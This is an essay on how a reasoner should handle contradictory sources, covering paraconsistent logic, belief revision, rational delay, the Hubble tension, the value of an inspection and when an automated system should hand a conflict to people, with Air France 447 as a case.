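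A statement can also return after a more reliable one has contradicted it, if the more reliable one is itself rejected. Suppose the technician has three sources, listed from most to least reliable. The control panel indicates that the pump is running, her colleague says that the valve is open and the pump has stopped, and the gauge indicates that the valve is shut. She accepts the panel's reading and skips her colleague's report, which contradicts it. Nothing she has accepted contradicts the gauge, so she believes that the valve is shut. If she had split her colleague's report into two entries, she would have skipped only what he said about the pump, and would believe that the valve is open. As with the unranked method, she has to decide whether one mistake discredits everything else he said.

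For the same reason, a low rank is a poor way to record that the gauge was faulty. Suppose the technician ranks *s* last when she hears from the engineer, and later finds out that her colleague looked at the wrong valve. Once she deletes his report, nothing contradicts *s*, so Roos's method restores it even though it came from a stuck gauge. An undercut statement has to be removed from the list, which is what contraction does.

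Roos's method also ignores how many sources agree. Suppose three independent gauges, each 90% reliable, read "shut", and a colleague who is 95% reliable says "open". If the technician ranks each statement by its best source, she sides with her colleague. But if "shut" and "open" were equally likely beforehand, the odds of "shut" are now

(0.9 / 0.1)³ × (0.05 / 0.95) = 729 / 19,

which is a probability of about 0.97. She could rank "shut" higher because three gauges support it, but then she has to work out the probabilities before she can set up the ranking.

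### Revision in LP

In classical AGM, revision simply adds any new information that is consistent with the old beliefs. Schwind and colleagues show that this rule is useless in LP, the three-valued logic with the values true, false and both. Assigning "both" to every simple statement makes every set of statements acceptable, so new information would always count as consistent with the old beliefs, and revision would never remove any of them.

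They get round this by looking only at the least contradictory assignments that fit the old beliefs, meaning those in which no "both" could become plain true or plain false without a misfit. They then propose these postulates:

- The revised beliefs imply the new information.
- If any of the least contradictory assignments for the old beliefs fit the new information, the revised beliefs consist of exactly those assignments and what follows from them.
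- Equivalent beliefs, revised by equivalent information, give equivalent results.
- Revising by "*p* and *q*" gives the same result as revising by *p* and then keeping the least contradictory assignments that fit *q*, provided there are some.

An optional postulate stops conflicts from spreading. If a simple statement is free of conflict in both the old beliefs and the new information, it stays free of conflict after revision.

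Schwind and colleagues prove that a revision method satisfies the four main postulates exactly when it works by ranking assignments. Each state of belief must have an ordering of all the assignments by plausibility, with the least contradictory ones for that state tied at the top. The revised beliefs are then those given by the most plausible assignments that fit the new information. The postulates put very few constraints on the ordering below the top, so whoever applies the method has to supply the rest.

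One way to supply it is to assign each change a penalty. Changing a statement from true to false, or the reverse, has a penalty of 1. Changing either value to "both" has a penalty of *c*, which the user sets. In one example, a person believes that twelve simple statements are all false, then receives information that she can accommodate in four ways.

| Statements reversed | Statements turned into "both" | Cost if *c* = 1 | Cost if *c* = 2 |
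|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

When *c* is 1, the three options that involve contradictions tie for best. When *c* is 2, the last two options tie, and above 2 the consistent option is the best. If *c* is below 1, she always prefers a contradiction to a reversal and never gives up an old belief.

The method works well when the technician already believes both *s* and not *s* and then learns that the pump has stopped. If *c* is at least 1, she changes her mind about the pump but still holds contradictory beliefs about the valve, as Schwind and colleagues wanted.

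It does badly when a conflict begins. Suppose she believes *s* and "not *s* or *d*" when her colleague reports not *s*. Two least contradictory assignments fit her old beliefs. In one, *s* and *d* are both simply true. In the other, *d* is false and *s* is both true and false, so "not *s*" is also true and "not *s* or *d*" is acceptable. Only the second assignment fits her colleague's report, so the second postulate makes her adopt it. She has to conclude that the pipe is wet, although nobody has said so and she believed until then that it was dry.

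She could avoid this by listing *d* as a separate belief. The two lists are equivalent in classical logic but not in LP, and Schwind and colleagues think it reasonable that they lead to different revisions. But when *d* is on the list, revision by cost keeps it whatever the value of *c*, so she still believes the pipe is dry after losing her only reason to believe it. The right result is for her to have no view about the pipe, and neither list produces it.

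### Entrenchment in a logic with marks

Coniglio, Figallo and Testa (2024), in *Paraconsistent Belief Revision*, bring another kind of ranking to the logics of formal inconsistency. Gärdenfors had proposed ordering beliefs by their entrenchment, roughly how hard they are to give up. An ordering of this kind works only if logically equivalent statements can replace each other everywhere, including after "not" and ○, and most logics in the family don't allow that. Coniglio and colleagues define one that does, called RCbr. In RCbr, an entrenchment ordering must satisfy five conditions:

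- If *q* is at least as entrenched as *p*, and *t* is at least as entrenched as *q*, then *t* is at least as entrenched as *p*.
- If *p* implies *q*, or *q* is a belief marked as settled, then *q* is at least as entrenched as *p*.
- "*p* and *q*" is at least as entrenched as one of its two parts.
- Statements that the person doesn't believe rank lowest, unless she believes everything.
- Only logical truths and marked statements can rank at the very top.

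The second condition's part about implication holds because nobody can give up *q* and consistently keep a belief that implies it. The part about marks prevents contraction from removing a settled belief, but not permanently. In RCbr, the technician can remove the mark on *r* first and then remove *r*. Coniglio and colleagues also discuss a stronger logic, RCie, in which every mark is itself settled, so she could never remove one. RCbr suits her much better because she may find out that the panel light was broken too.

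Entrenchment can solve the problem that put *r* at risk when the technician contracted her belief set by *s*. In the standard construction, which *Source-Sensitive Belief Change* (Ebrahimi 2017) restates, a belief *q* survives contraction by *s* only if "*s* or *q*" is more entrenched than *s*. Her belief in "*s* or *r*" would survive the loss of the gauge, because the panel supports *r* independently. So "*s* or *r*" is more entrenched than *s*, and she keeps *r*. Her only reason for *d* is *s*, so "*s* or *d*" is no more entrenched than *s*, and she drops *d*. She gets the right results only because the ordering already reflects which source supports which belief.

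### Where the ranking comes from

Each method relies on a ranking that someone has to provide. Testa and colleagues use a selection among the largest parts, Roos uses a ranking of statements, Schwind and colleagues use an ordering of assignments or a value for *c*, and Coniglio and colleagues use an entrenchment ordering fixed before contraction begins. The theorems specify the form of the ranking but don't determine whether the gauge should rank above the colleague.

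Ebrahimi assigns a degree of reliability to a claim together with its source, since a colleague may know a lot about valves and little about electrics. A source can add a belief if its reliability on that point is above the minimum, but it can remove one only if its reliability exceeds the belief's entrenchment. An equally reliable colleague therefore adds "open" without removing "shut", and the technician holds both beliefs. Ebrahimi takes the degrees of reliability as given, says they aren't easy to compute, and leaves that job to another field.

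Each source's past record is the obvious basis for a ranking, but converting it into one isn't straightforward. Coniglio and colleagues mention that probability may influence entrenchment, but an ordering by probability alone breaks their third condition, because a conjunction is often less probable than either of its parts. A ranking also omits how much more reliable one source is than another. Roos's method would have the technician believe the gauge outright whether it is only slightly more reliable than the colleague or never errs. She can prevent this by ranking one report above another only when the resulting probability is high enough for belief, and leaving closer cases unranked.

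If her sources are equally good, she can't honestly rank one above the other, and she needs new information about one of them, such as the engineer's discovery. Testa describes a similar case in *Paraconsistent Belief Revision Based on a Formal Consistency Operator*, about the Mars rover Curiosity. Its map shows a clear path, but its sensors detect a large object ahead. Testa asks whether the rover should rely on the map, rely on the sensors, or refer the conflict to its human controller.

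## Holding both beliefs provisionally while inquiry goes on

The engineer who could tell the technician which source to trust may take an hour to arrive. On the arguments so far, the technician should suspend judgment about the valve until then. But she can't do that the instant her colleague speaks, and some philosophers think an inquirer can have reasons to accept both sides even when her present evidence doesn't support doing so.

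### Attitudes held while reasoning is unfinished

Staffel's *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes* divides inquiry into collecting evidence and working out what that evidence shows. An attitude is terminal if it concludes a piece of reasoning about the evidence, and transitional if a person holds it along the way. In one of her examples, a murderer called Manny plants evidence to frame Fred. Detective Fletcher looks over the evidence and forms a transitional confidence of 90% that Fred did it. When she goes through the same evidence more carefully, she notices that it doesn't fit together, and she ends with a terminal confidence of 2%.

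Staffel thinks Fletcher's first response was rational, although her total evidence pointed to a frame-up all along. Fletcher would have been irrational to think Fred innocent before she noticed anything wrong. The usual definitions of justification don't allow for this, because they compare an attitude with all of a person's evidence, however far she has got in thinking about it. One could reply that reasoning creates new evidence, so Fletcher's evidence did point to Fred's guilt at first. Staffel finds this strange, since Fletcher learned nothing new about Fred and would naturally say that she had misread the evidence.

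Degrees of confidence and suspended judgments can be transitional, but outright beliefs can't if Friedman is right that believing an answer means treating the question as settled. Staffel relies on this view but invites readers who reject it to substitute their own. People are reluctant to act on a transitional attitude, assert it or adjust their other beliefs to it, unless they run out of time.

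Before her colleague speaks, the technician believes that the valve is shut, with a confidence of 0.95. His certainty might impress her so much that she drops to 0.2, until she remembers that the gauge rarely fails and settles at 0.5. The 0.2 is transitional, so she shouldn't unscrew anything because of it. The 0.5 and the suspended judgment that goes with it are terminal, because she has finished working out what her two sources show. Her inquiry continues, and she will have more to work out when the engineer reports. She doesn't need to believe both sources at any point.

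### The time it takes to respond

She may go on believing that the valve is shut for a few seconds after her colleague contradicts her. Podgorski (2017) argues in *Rational Delay* that the most common ways of stating the requirements of rationality wrongly count this as irrational. Na'aman sets out the argument in detail in *Emotions and Process Rationality*. The argument is against the rule that a person must have an attitude whenever her reasons at that time favour it, and must lack it whenever they count against it.

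1. People need time to respond to a new reason.
2. So for a while a person has the new reason and still has her old attitude.
3. The rule makes her irrational during that time, however short it is.
4. She could obey the rule only if her attitudes changed at the same instant as her reasons, and then she wouldn't be responding to her reasons at all.

Giving people a fixed interval to adopt the new attitude doesn't solve the problem, because no interval works for everyone. With a short one, people who think at a normal speed would still count as irrational, and a long one would permit dawdling. A technician knocked unconscious by a falling pipe isn't irrational for failing to finish her thought, however long the interval. Podgorski concludes that the basic rules of rationality govern processes such as deliberation and don't directly govern states such as belief. A slow response is then faulty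 only if something went wrong in the process, for example if the person stopped deliberating because she didn't like where it was leading.

Brian Hedden holds the opposite view, that all the basic requirements of rationality concern a person's state at a single time. In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski answers that Hedden's case against requirements that extend over time doesn't affect rules about processes. Defenders of Hedden's view could also treat the instantaneous rule as an ideal that nobody reaches, much as Christensen thinks that even the best response can fall short of a standard of rationality. The technician would then not be to blame. But this is an odd ideal for a person who learns from evidence, because step 4 implies that anyone who met it wouldn't be learning.

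Rational delay could even excuse the technician for briefly believing both sources. She might take her colleague's word automatically, as people usually do, and only then remember the gauge. She would then hold contradictory beliefs and need a moment to sort them out. Unlike Smith's quiz contestant, she can see which beliefs conflict, so the excuse lasts only as long as it takes her to compare them.

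One of Podgorski's sample rules is too lenient here. It requires a person considering a claim to take into account only the evidence for and against it, and to conclude by believing it only if the evidence she has considered favours it sufficiently. If the technician considers the gauge reading in the morning, then forgets it and considers only her colleague's report at lunch, she obeys the rule both times and still ends up with contradictory beliefs. Podgorski would need a further rule about recalling relevant evidence, or about what to do when two conclusions contradict each other.

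Na'aman allows that there may be a rule against believing an explicit contradiction, but it would concern a single belief, not how several beliefs fit together. On this view, a pair of contradictory beliefs may be a sign that someone is still thinking, but that would not excuse a single belief that a valve is both shut and not shut.

### Accepting both for the sake of later evidence

Lo Guercio and Szmuc describe a reason for accepting both sides of a contradiction, and this reason could last for years. They distinguish synchronic rationality, which concerns what a person's evidence supports now, from diachronic rationality, which concerns forming rational beliefs in the long term. Accepting a contradictory pair is never synchronically rational. But a scientist may rationally accept a claim that her evidence doesn't yet support if accepting it helps her inquiry. She might have no better explanation,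 expect more evidence soon, or see an easy way to test the claim.

In support of this, Lo Guercio and Szmuc point out that scientists who accept two conflicting claims also try hard to resolve the conflict, which would be difficult to understand if the scientists thought their evidence supported both. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, also denies that rational belief must be proportioned to the evidence, and argues that dynamic considerations matter to epistemic rationality. If he is right, Lo Guercio and Szmuc's opponents can't dismiss long-run reasons as merely practical.

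The proposal depends on the premise that a scientist who suspended judgment would be "suspending the investigation". Friedman's view, as Staffel reports it, implies nearly the reverse. Friedman classes suspended judgment with wondering and curiosity as an inquiring attitude, while believing an answer closes the question. On this view, it is incoherent to believe that the valve is shut while inquiring whether it is. If a technician believed both sources, each belief would close the question.

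Friedman may be too strict, because people do double-check things they believe. A technician can be sure that a valve is shut and still look again before she unscrews the joint. But even if Friedman is wrong about belief, Lo Guercio and Szmuc's premise is false, since a technician who has no opinion about the valve can still call an engineer. Suspending judgment doesn't guarantee that she will. Staffel, for example, considers it an open question what the largest prime number below 1,000 is, and has no interest in finding out. Whether the technician ought to look further depends partly on how much time, effort or money that would take.

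Perhaps "accept" should mean something weaker than "believe". Philosophers often use the word for treating a claim as true for some purpose, as when an engineer designs a bridge using Newtonian physics, which she knows is incorrect. Lo Guercio and Szmuc say that scientists provisionally accept both claims to see where each leads. The technician can see where each report leads by supposing them one at a time. If the valve is shut, the pipe will be dry, and if it is open, the pipe will be wet, so she should look at the pipe. She can reason with these two conditionals without accepting either report. If she used both reports as premises in one argument, she would predict a pipe that is both dry and wet, and looking at it wouldn't tell her which source was wrong.

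Staffel discusses two other attitudes that keep research going without belief. Michele Palmira's "hypothesis" is a leaning towards one answer that leads a person to try to establish it. Will Fleisher's "endorsement" is a researcher's commitment to a favoured theory, which she defends and builds her work on before the evidence is conclusive. Both explain why a scientist might put years into an unproven claim, and neither requires her to take the same attitude to its negation. If two rival teams endorse opposite sides, the field explores both without anyone having to accept a contradiction.

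### Reasoning in time steps

Active logic treats drawing a conclusion as something that takes time, whereas in the logics described so far, a set of statements has all its consequences at once. Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues (2008), in *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world*, developed it for computer programs that have to act before they finish reasoning. The program reasons in numbered steps, and its beliefs at each step depend on its beliefs at the step before. The simplest program in the paper has five rules.

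- **Clock:** if it believes that the time is step *t*, it next believes that the time is step *t* + 1.
- **Inheritance:** it carries each belief forward to the next step, unless it also believes the negation. (The clock belief is an exception.)
- **Contradiction:** if it believes *p* and not *p* at step *t*, it records at the next step that the two conflicted at *t*.
- **Memory:** if it believes *p* at step *t*, it records at the next step that it believed *p* at *t*.
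- **Inference:** from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" it infers *q* at the next step, unless it also believes the negation of either premise.

Suppose the technician reasons by these rules and starts with both reports, the running pump (*r*) and her two conditionals.

| Step | Beliefs about the plant | Records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *s*; not *s*; *r*; if *s* then *d*; if *r* then *e* | none |
| 1 | *r*; if *s* then *d*; if *r* then *e*; *e* | *s* and not *s* conflicted at step 0, and she believed each of them then |
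| 2 | the same as at step 1 | the same, with her beliefs at step 1 added |

She concludes that the power is on (*e*) but draws no conclusion about whether the pipe is dry (*d*) or about the fire. The contradictory pair lasts exactly one step. Anderson and colleagues also provide a rule for recording what one does *not* believe. Using it, she notes at step 2 that she believed neither *s* nor not *s* at step 1, which amounts to suspending judgment.

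The record of the conflict is a belief that she can reason from. She can look for the cause, avoid using either claim for now, or reinstate one of them. If the engineer finds that the gauge is stuck, she can reinstate not *s*. External revision, by contrast, always keeps the newer claim. The five rules don't cover when to reinstate a belief, so the program's designer has to add rules for that.

The order in which she learns things can cause trouble. Suppose she reads the gauge at step 0 and, by the time her colleague speaks at step 1, has inferred that the pipe is dry (*d*). At step 2 she drops both *s* and not *s*, but she keeps *d* because nobody has denied it, even though she has lost her only reason for believing it.

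The result is worse in a second case, where she starts with "the valve is shut", "if the valve is shut, the pipe is dry" and "the pipe is wet". At step 1 she infers that the pipe is dry, so she believes both *d* and not *d*. At step 2 she inherits neither, but she still has the two premises that led to *d*, so she infers it again, while nothing restores not *d*. If she does no further reasoning about the conflict, she ends up believing that the pipe is dry after seeing that it was wet.

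Anderson and colleagues expect designers to adapt the inheritance rule to the program and its circumstances. To avoid both errors, the rules would have to track which beliefs came from which, as justification logic does by naming the reason for each belief.

### Inconsistencies that nobody has noticed

At step 0 of the wet-pipe example, the technician hasn't yet worked out that her three beliefs are inconsistent. Anderson and colleagues use an "apperception function" to describe how the world seems to someone in that position. The function labels the simple statements in her beliefs so that two occurrences of the same statement can count as different statements. It is as if she hadn't realised that "the pipe" in her manual is the wet one in front of her. Read this way, her beliefs are consistent, and she can reason from them classically without being able to infer everything.

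Labels can always make her beliefs about the plant consistent, since one can give every occurrence its own label. But then she could infer hardly anything, because the "valve" in her conditional would never match the "valve" on her gauge. An earlier version of the theory avoided this by erasing the labels after each step. Johan Hovold showed that erasing them brings explosion back:

1. From "the pipe is not dry", infer "if the pipe is dry, the plant is on fire". This is classically valid, and labelling *s* differently in its two occurrences makes the three beliefs consistent for now.
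2. Erase the labels.
3. Label "the pipe is not dry" differently, so that it no longer conflicts with anything. From *s* and the two conditionals, infer that the plant is on fire.

This is close to Turing's objection to Wittgenstein, since neither inference uses an open contradiction. Anderson and colleagues responded by keeping the labels in their definition of what follows. They add that a working program can still erase the labels if it lacks the rule used in step 1, as the program with five rules does.

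*A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Gutsche, gives each agent a list of explicit beliefs and a "closure function", without using a clock or labels. The function returns everything the agent can infer from a list. It can omit valid inferences, so an inconsistent list needn't lead to every conclusion. Gutsche's example is someone who pays €10 a month for a subscription that halves all prices, spends €100 a year at the reduced prices, and thinks the subscription saves money. The fee comes to €120 a year and the discount to €100, but someone who never does the sum won't find out that the subscription loses money.

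In a longer example, Alice finds a restaurant cheap and thinks that no restaurant is both cheap and expensive. She also thinks that if she finds a restaurant cheap, Bob does too, and that if Bob calls a restaurant cheap, she finds it expensive. These beliefs are inconsistent. But suppose she draws an inference only when its premises and conclusion all concern the same question, either how she would class the restaurant or how Bob would. She then infers that she doesn't find it expensive and that Bob finds it cheap, but she never combines these two conclusions.

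Closure functions and active logic describe different ways of failing to notice an inconsistency. Gutsche requires that applying a closure function twice give nothing more than applying it once, so whatever Alice could reach by any number of steps counts as already inferred. If she misses an inconsistency, she therefore can't find it with her present way of reasoning, and the model represents finding it later as a change of closure function. In active logic, the technician misses the conflict over the pipe only because her reasoning hasn't reached it yet. Active logic thus suits rational delay better, while Gutsche's model suits the whale questions, which some people might never have connected if nobody had asked.

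An agent may not need to notice an inconsistency to remove it. Gutsche cites experiments by Jérôme Euzenat with artificial agents that sorted objects into classes and kept rules for translating each other's classes. The agents revised a rule whenever it made communication fail. They always ended up with consistent rules, provided each agent eventually used all of its own. Gutsche leaves to future work the question of when this holds for agents in general.

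### Two values for the expansion of the universe

For more than a decade, cosmologists have lived with a known conflict over the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is now expanding. It is measured in kilometres per second per megaparsec (3.26 million light years), so a value of 70 means that a galaxy one megaparsec further away recedes 70 kilometres per second faster.

One group of methods measures the expansion rate locally. Astronomers find the distances of nearby stars of known brightness, use them to calibrate exploding stars in more distant galaxies, and compare the distances of those galaxies with how fast they are receding. In 2025 the H0 Distance Network, a collaboration that pooled several local methods, obtained 73.50 ± 0.81. The other group starts from the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmologists fit their standard model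 of the universe to the pattern in this radiation and calculate what the expansion rate should be today. In the same year, researchers with the South Pole Telescope combined their data with those of two other instruments and obtained 67.24 ± 0.35.

The gap is 6.26, and its standard error is √(0.81² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.88. The two values are about seven standard errors apart, so chance isn't a plausible explanation if both error estimates are right. However, local measurements don't all agree. Wendy Freedman's team reported about 70.4 in 2025, with a total uncertainty of nearly 2, which is compatible with either value.

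This looks like the best case for Lo Guercio and Szmuc. Both methods have an excellent record, work continues on both, and nobody thinks the field should stop until someone finds the mistake. But it differs from the valve case in two ways. First, "the rate is about 67" and "the rate is about 73" can't both be true, but both would be false if the rate were 70. Second, the lower value depends on the standard model, because the background radiation alone supports only the conditional claim that if the model is right, the rate is about 67. A cosmologist can consistently believe this conditional, believe that the rate is about 73, and conclude that the model is wrong. Another can trust the model and suspect an error in the local distances.

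An astronomer can also explore what each value implies without accepting both. If the universe is flat and matter makes up 31.5% of its contents, an expansion rate of 67.24 would make it about 13.8 billion years old, and a rate of 73.50 would make it about 12.7 billion. The astronomer can compare each figure with the ages of the oldest stars without believing either.

Cosmologists therefore seem to believe that each method yielded its value, not that both values are correct. Some endorse one value, in Fleisher's sense, and spend years defending it. Others suspend judgment, which on Staffel's definition is a terminal attitude if they have finished assessing the data they have, even if the inquiry continues. Many also use a round 70 in calculations where the difference hardly matters. This is acceptance for a purpose and doesn't commit them to any view about the true rate.

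A cosmologist might still believe both values without comparing them, as Andy did with his two maps of London, if she used 67 when thinking about the early universe and 73 when thinking about nearby galaxies. We could find out by asking her what the expansion rate is. If she gave two numbers and the method behind each, she would be reporting the evidence, as the technician does when she writes in the log that the gauge reads "shut" and her colleague says "open".

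## When to investigate, and when the investigator must be a person

The technician can log that the gauge reads "shut" and that her colleague says "open" without committing herself to anything false, but she still has to decide whether to unscrew the joint. Carnielli and Rodrigues, whose logic lets her record both reports, say that such a conflict calls for more investigation. Testa asks whether a rover with conflicting data should refer the matter to its human controllers. Calling in a person is a separate recommendation from investigating, and it needs an extra premise.

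### The argument for new evidence

1. The technician's evidence supports "shut" and "open" equally, and she has finished working out what it shows.
2. Reasoning draws out what her evidence implies but doesn't add to it.
3. More reasoning therefore won't justify either belief about the valve.
4. Only new evidence can.
5. She can get new evidence, and it is worth what it costs.
6. So she should investigate.

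Two conflicting reports don't guarantee that premise 1 is true. Suppose she touched the pipe on her way in and it was wet, and she knows that the pipe is dry whenever the valve is shut. She can then infer from what she already knew that the valve is open.

But she can sometimes investigate before she finishes reasoning. Smith points out that someone who can't tell what her evidence supports can either think harder about it or look for more evidence to clarify her position, and looking is often more efficient. Anita, the quiz contestant with one wrong answer in a hundred, could compare her reasons for every answer, but it would be much quicker to ask the quizmaster which one was wrong, search the internet or check with other people. Likewise, a technician who can't remember whether this was the wet pipe should touch it again. And if she already knows that her evidence is evenly balanced, thinking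 harder won't settle the matter, because she has nothing left to work out.

Premise 2 holds for paraconsistent logics too. In classical logic, every conclusion follows from her inconsistent list, so a paraconsistent logic can only allow fewer. This is useful when it stops her from inferring a fire, but it gives her no reason to prefer one source. She can use belief revision to choose one, but only after someone has ranked the sources, and that ranking must be based on evidence about them.

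Premise 5 can fail because there is no more evidence to find. Basu (2026), in *How a computer might think*, distinguishes "not known yet" from "cannot be known" and gives each its own value in two five-valued logics inspired by Belnap's. If someone moved the valve an hour ago and nobody recorded its earlier position, the technician may never learn what it was. She should then suspend judgment for good and stop looking. The extra value lets her record that a question cannot be answered, but she has to find that out by other means.

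### What an inspection is worth

New evidence can also cost too much. Suppose that proceeding with the job costs 100 if the valve is open, because the room floods, and nothing if it is shut. Halting the job costs 10 either way. An inspection costs 2 and always gives the right answer, after which the technician proceeds if the valve is shut and halts if it is open. If *p* is the probability that the valve is open, the expected losses are:

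- proceed: 100*p*
- halt: 10
- inspect: 2 + 10*p*

At even odds these come to 50 for proceeding, 10 for halting and 7 for inspecting, so she should inspect. Inspecting is the best of the three whenever *p* is between 2/90, or about 2%, and 80%. It beats proceeding when 2 + 10*p* is less than 100*p*, which gives the lower limit, and it beats halting when 2 + 10*p* is less than 10, which gives the upper one.

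The table compares the valve case with three other situations, assuming, as before, that each source is independently right 95% of the time and that "shut" and "open" start out equally likely. The last column gives the most she should pay for a conclusive inspection.

| What the technician has to go on | Probability of "open" | Proceed | Halt | Inspect | Most an inspection is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
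| Gauge and colleague both say "shut" | 0.003 | 0.3 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Gauge says "shut", nobody else consulted | 0.05 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Gauge says "shut", colleague says "open" | 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Gauge and colleague both say "open" | 0.997 | 99.7 | 10 | 12.0 | 0.03 |

She should inspect even when the gauge is her only source and she justifiably believes it, because it is worth giving up 2 to rule out a 5% chance of a flood. The conflict raises the value of an inspection only from 4.5 to 5, but it raises the expected loss from proceeding without one by much more. An inspection would be worth most, 9, if the probability of "open" were 0.1, where proceeding and halting are equally good. So whether to investigate depends on whether the answer could change what she does and how much loss that would prevent, and a conflict between sources is only a rough sign of this.

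Few inspections are conclusive. If the inspector is right with probability *r*, whichever way the valve is set, and the technician acts on what he says, her expected loss at even odds is

2 + ½ × 100(1 − *r*) + ½ × 10 = 7 + 50(1 − *r*).

This is below 10, the loss from halting, only if *r* is above 0.94. Asking a third source as good as the first two would bring the loss to 9.5, barely better than halting, and only if that source is independent of the others. If a second colleague reads the same stuck gauge, he will say "shut" too.

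Waiting also adds to the expected loss. If each minute of delay adds 0.1, an engineer who takes an hour to arrive raises the expected loss of inspecting by 6, to 13, so the technician should halt.

### Access, skill and authority

None of this implies that the investigator has to be a person. Suppose a control program, rather than the technician, receives the gauge reading and the colleague's report. The case for investigating supports calling a person only if that person has access, skill or authority that the program lacks. If the program can point a camera at the valve stem and check a flow meter downstream, it can do the inspection itself for 2. Calling an engineer who charges 4 and is no more reliable would raise the expected loss from 7 to 9.

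Sometimes only one person knows the answer. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how programs built on language models go wrong, gives the example of a music tutoring program whose user complains, "this is too slow". She might mean the playback speed, the pace of the lessons or the timing of a segment. The program can't proceed safely until it finds out which, and the obvious way is to ask her.

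The Mars rover has better access to the evidence than its controllers on Earth. It can drive to one side and look at the object from another angle, while they have only the map and the sensor data it sends them. The controllers might still be more skilled at telling a boulder from a shadow. Whether people are more skilled than machines has to be tested for each task, and the result can change as programs improve.

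Authority, unlike the other two, doesn't help find out whether the valve is shut. A plant may require a supervisor to approve any job that could flood a room. Her approval doesn't make the valve any more likely to be shut, so the program should send her the odds and the costs, and she may well order an inspection.

An agent may also be unable to check a fault in its own reasoning. Aisha, the pilot short of oxygen, couldn't tell whether her thinking was sound by thinking more, so she needed a co-pilot with a mask. A program that detects a possible fault in its own processing also needs a check that wouldn't fail for the same reason, but a separate instrument or program might do as well as a person.

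### Reporting a conflict, or stopping

In *How a computer should think* (1977), Belnap left the investigation to the user. He wanted the computer to report any contradiction it found, by answering "both", and to keep answering questions about other subjects. He didn't ask it to choose which source to give up, because he knew of no practical method a machine could follow to make that choice.

This division of work is sensible if the user can investigate. But "both" alone gives her little to start from, because it leaves out which sources disagreed, when they reported and whether they had looked at the same valve.

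A stricter policy is to stop at the first contradiction. Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, train language models to do this on short logic problems with facts, rules and yes-or-no questions. The model must check whether the premises are consistent before answering. If they aren't, it must halt, and the correct answer to every question is then "false". Bao and colleagues chose this convention partly so that they could score each answer as right or wrong.

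The convention would be dangerous in the technician's plant. Her list contains a contradiction about the valve, so the system would answer "false" if asked whether the pump was running, even though nobody has disputed that it is running. A maintenance worker might then reach into the pump. Belnap's computer would answer "told true" about the pump and "both" about the valve. If a system has to stop altogether, "no answer" is safer than "false".

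The experiments are more useful for testing whether models respond to contradictory premises at all. Three small models, BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama, answered every question correctly on the original problems. After Bao and colleagues inserted a contradictory fact, none of the three got any problem entirely right. But they also got fewer than 30% of the problems entirely right when an essential rule was removed, which creates no contradiction, so contradictions weren't their only difficulty. The much larger GPT-4o gave the required answer to 56% of 800 questions, and Gemma-3-4B to about 44%. When the premises were "if A then B", "A" and "not B", GPT-4o often wrote that they conflicted and then concluded B anyway.

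A coin toss would score about 50% on these questions. The 56% may overstate how often GPT-4o responded to the conflict, because questions whose answer was already "false" could be answered correctly without doing so. It also can't be compared directly with the small models' zero, because they got credit for a problem only if every answer in it was right. GPT-4o is an old model, so its score is a poor guide to current systems. The failure is still worth testing for, since a program can print a warning about a conflict and then act as though there were none.

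Bao and colleagues then trained two models in four stages. The first two stages taught the models to check for consistency first and to prefer halting to continuing. A model trained only this way could still score 1.000 on the original rules but 0.327 on a logically equivalent rewording. The other two stages penalised the models for responding differently to equivalent wordings and rewarded them for agreeing with a program that works out the right answer. After all four stages, both models scored 1.000 on the contradictory problems. However, the test problems came from the same template as the training problems, and a contradiction between two explicit premises is much easier to find than one between a maintenance log and a photograph. The benchmark also rewards a model for stopping but not for asking for help.

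Zhou and colleagues treat contradictions as exceptions, the software term for events that interrupt a program's normal course. They compiled a list of 36 kinds of exception from 55 earlier studies. The list has separate entries for contradictory reasoning, in which a program asserts both a claim and its negation, for conflicts within a store of knowledge, and for conflicts between agents. Their framework classifies each exception and selects a prepared response. They found that existing systems generally lacked an orderly way to escalate a problem when the first attempt to fix it failed.

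The distinction between these entries matters because they need different remedies. If the program has made a slip in its reasoning, it may help to generate several answers and penalise those that contradict themselves. If the gauge and the colleague disagree, that remedy would just favour an answer that sided with one of them and hide the conflict from the user. The program should classify the valve conflict as a disagreement between sources and look for new evidence. Zhou and colleagues tested their framework on only one program, AutoPR, where it recovered from a reasoning error that had caused a later failure. That shows the design can work, but not how often it would classify a conflict correctly.

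### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed in the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French air accident investigators, the BEA, concluded in their final report in July 2012 that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, causing the readings to disagree. The flight computers detected the disagreement, and the autopilot disconnected 4 minutes and 23 seconds before the recordings ended. The captain was resting, so the two co-pilots had to fly by hand.

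The machine stopped relying on the conflicting sources and handed over to trained people, as many people would want it to. Within 11 seconds one co-pilot said, "we've lost the speeds", so the crew knew that something was wrong with the airspeed. The airline had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither co-pilot called for it. The procedure uses the aircraft's pitch (how far the nose points up or down) and engine thrust, so pilots can follow it without working out which reading is right.

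Instead, the pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. In less than a minute it was outside the limits for sustained flight. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it.

The other co-pilot was trying to find the fault. According to the BEA, he seemed to put this ahead of watching the flight path, so at first he didn't notice the climb. He read out message after message from the central display, but none identified the problem. Then he switched his colleague's instruments to a different source of speed data. The original source was about to recover, so the switch unintentionally prolonged the false reading.

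No airspeed display was wrong for more than about a minute during this first phase. If the crew had held a suitable pitch and thrust, the conflict would probably have ended without any investigation. The inspection calculation assumes that the valve stays as it is while the technician looks, so she loses only time and money. An aircraft in flight keeps changing, so the crew had to make it safe before looking for the cause.

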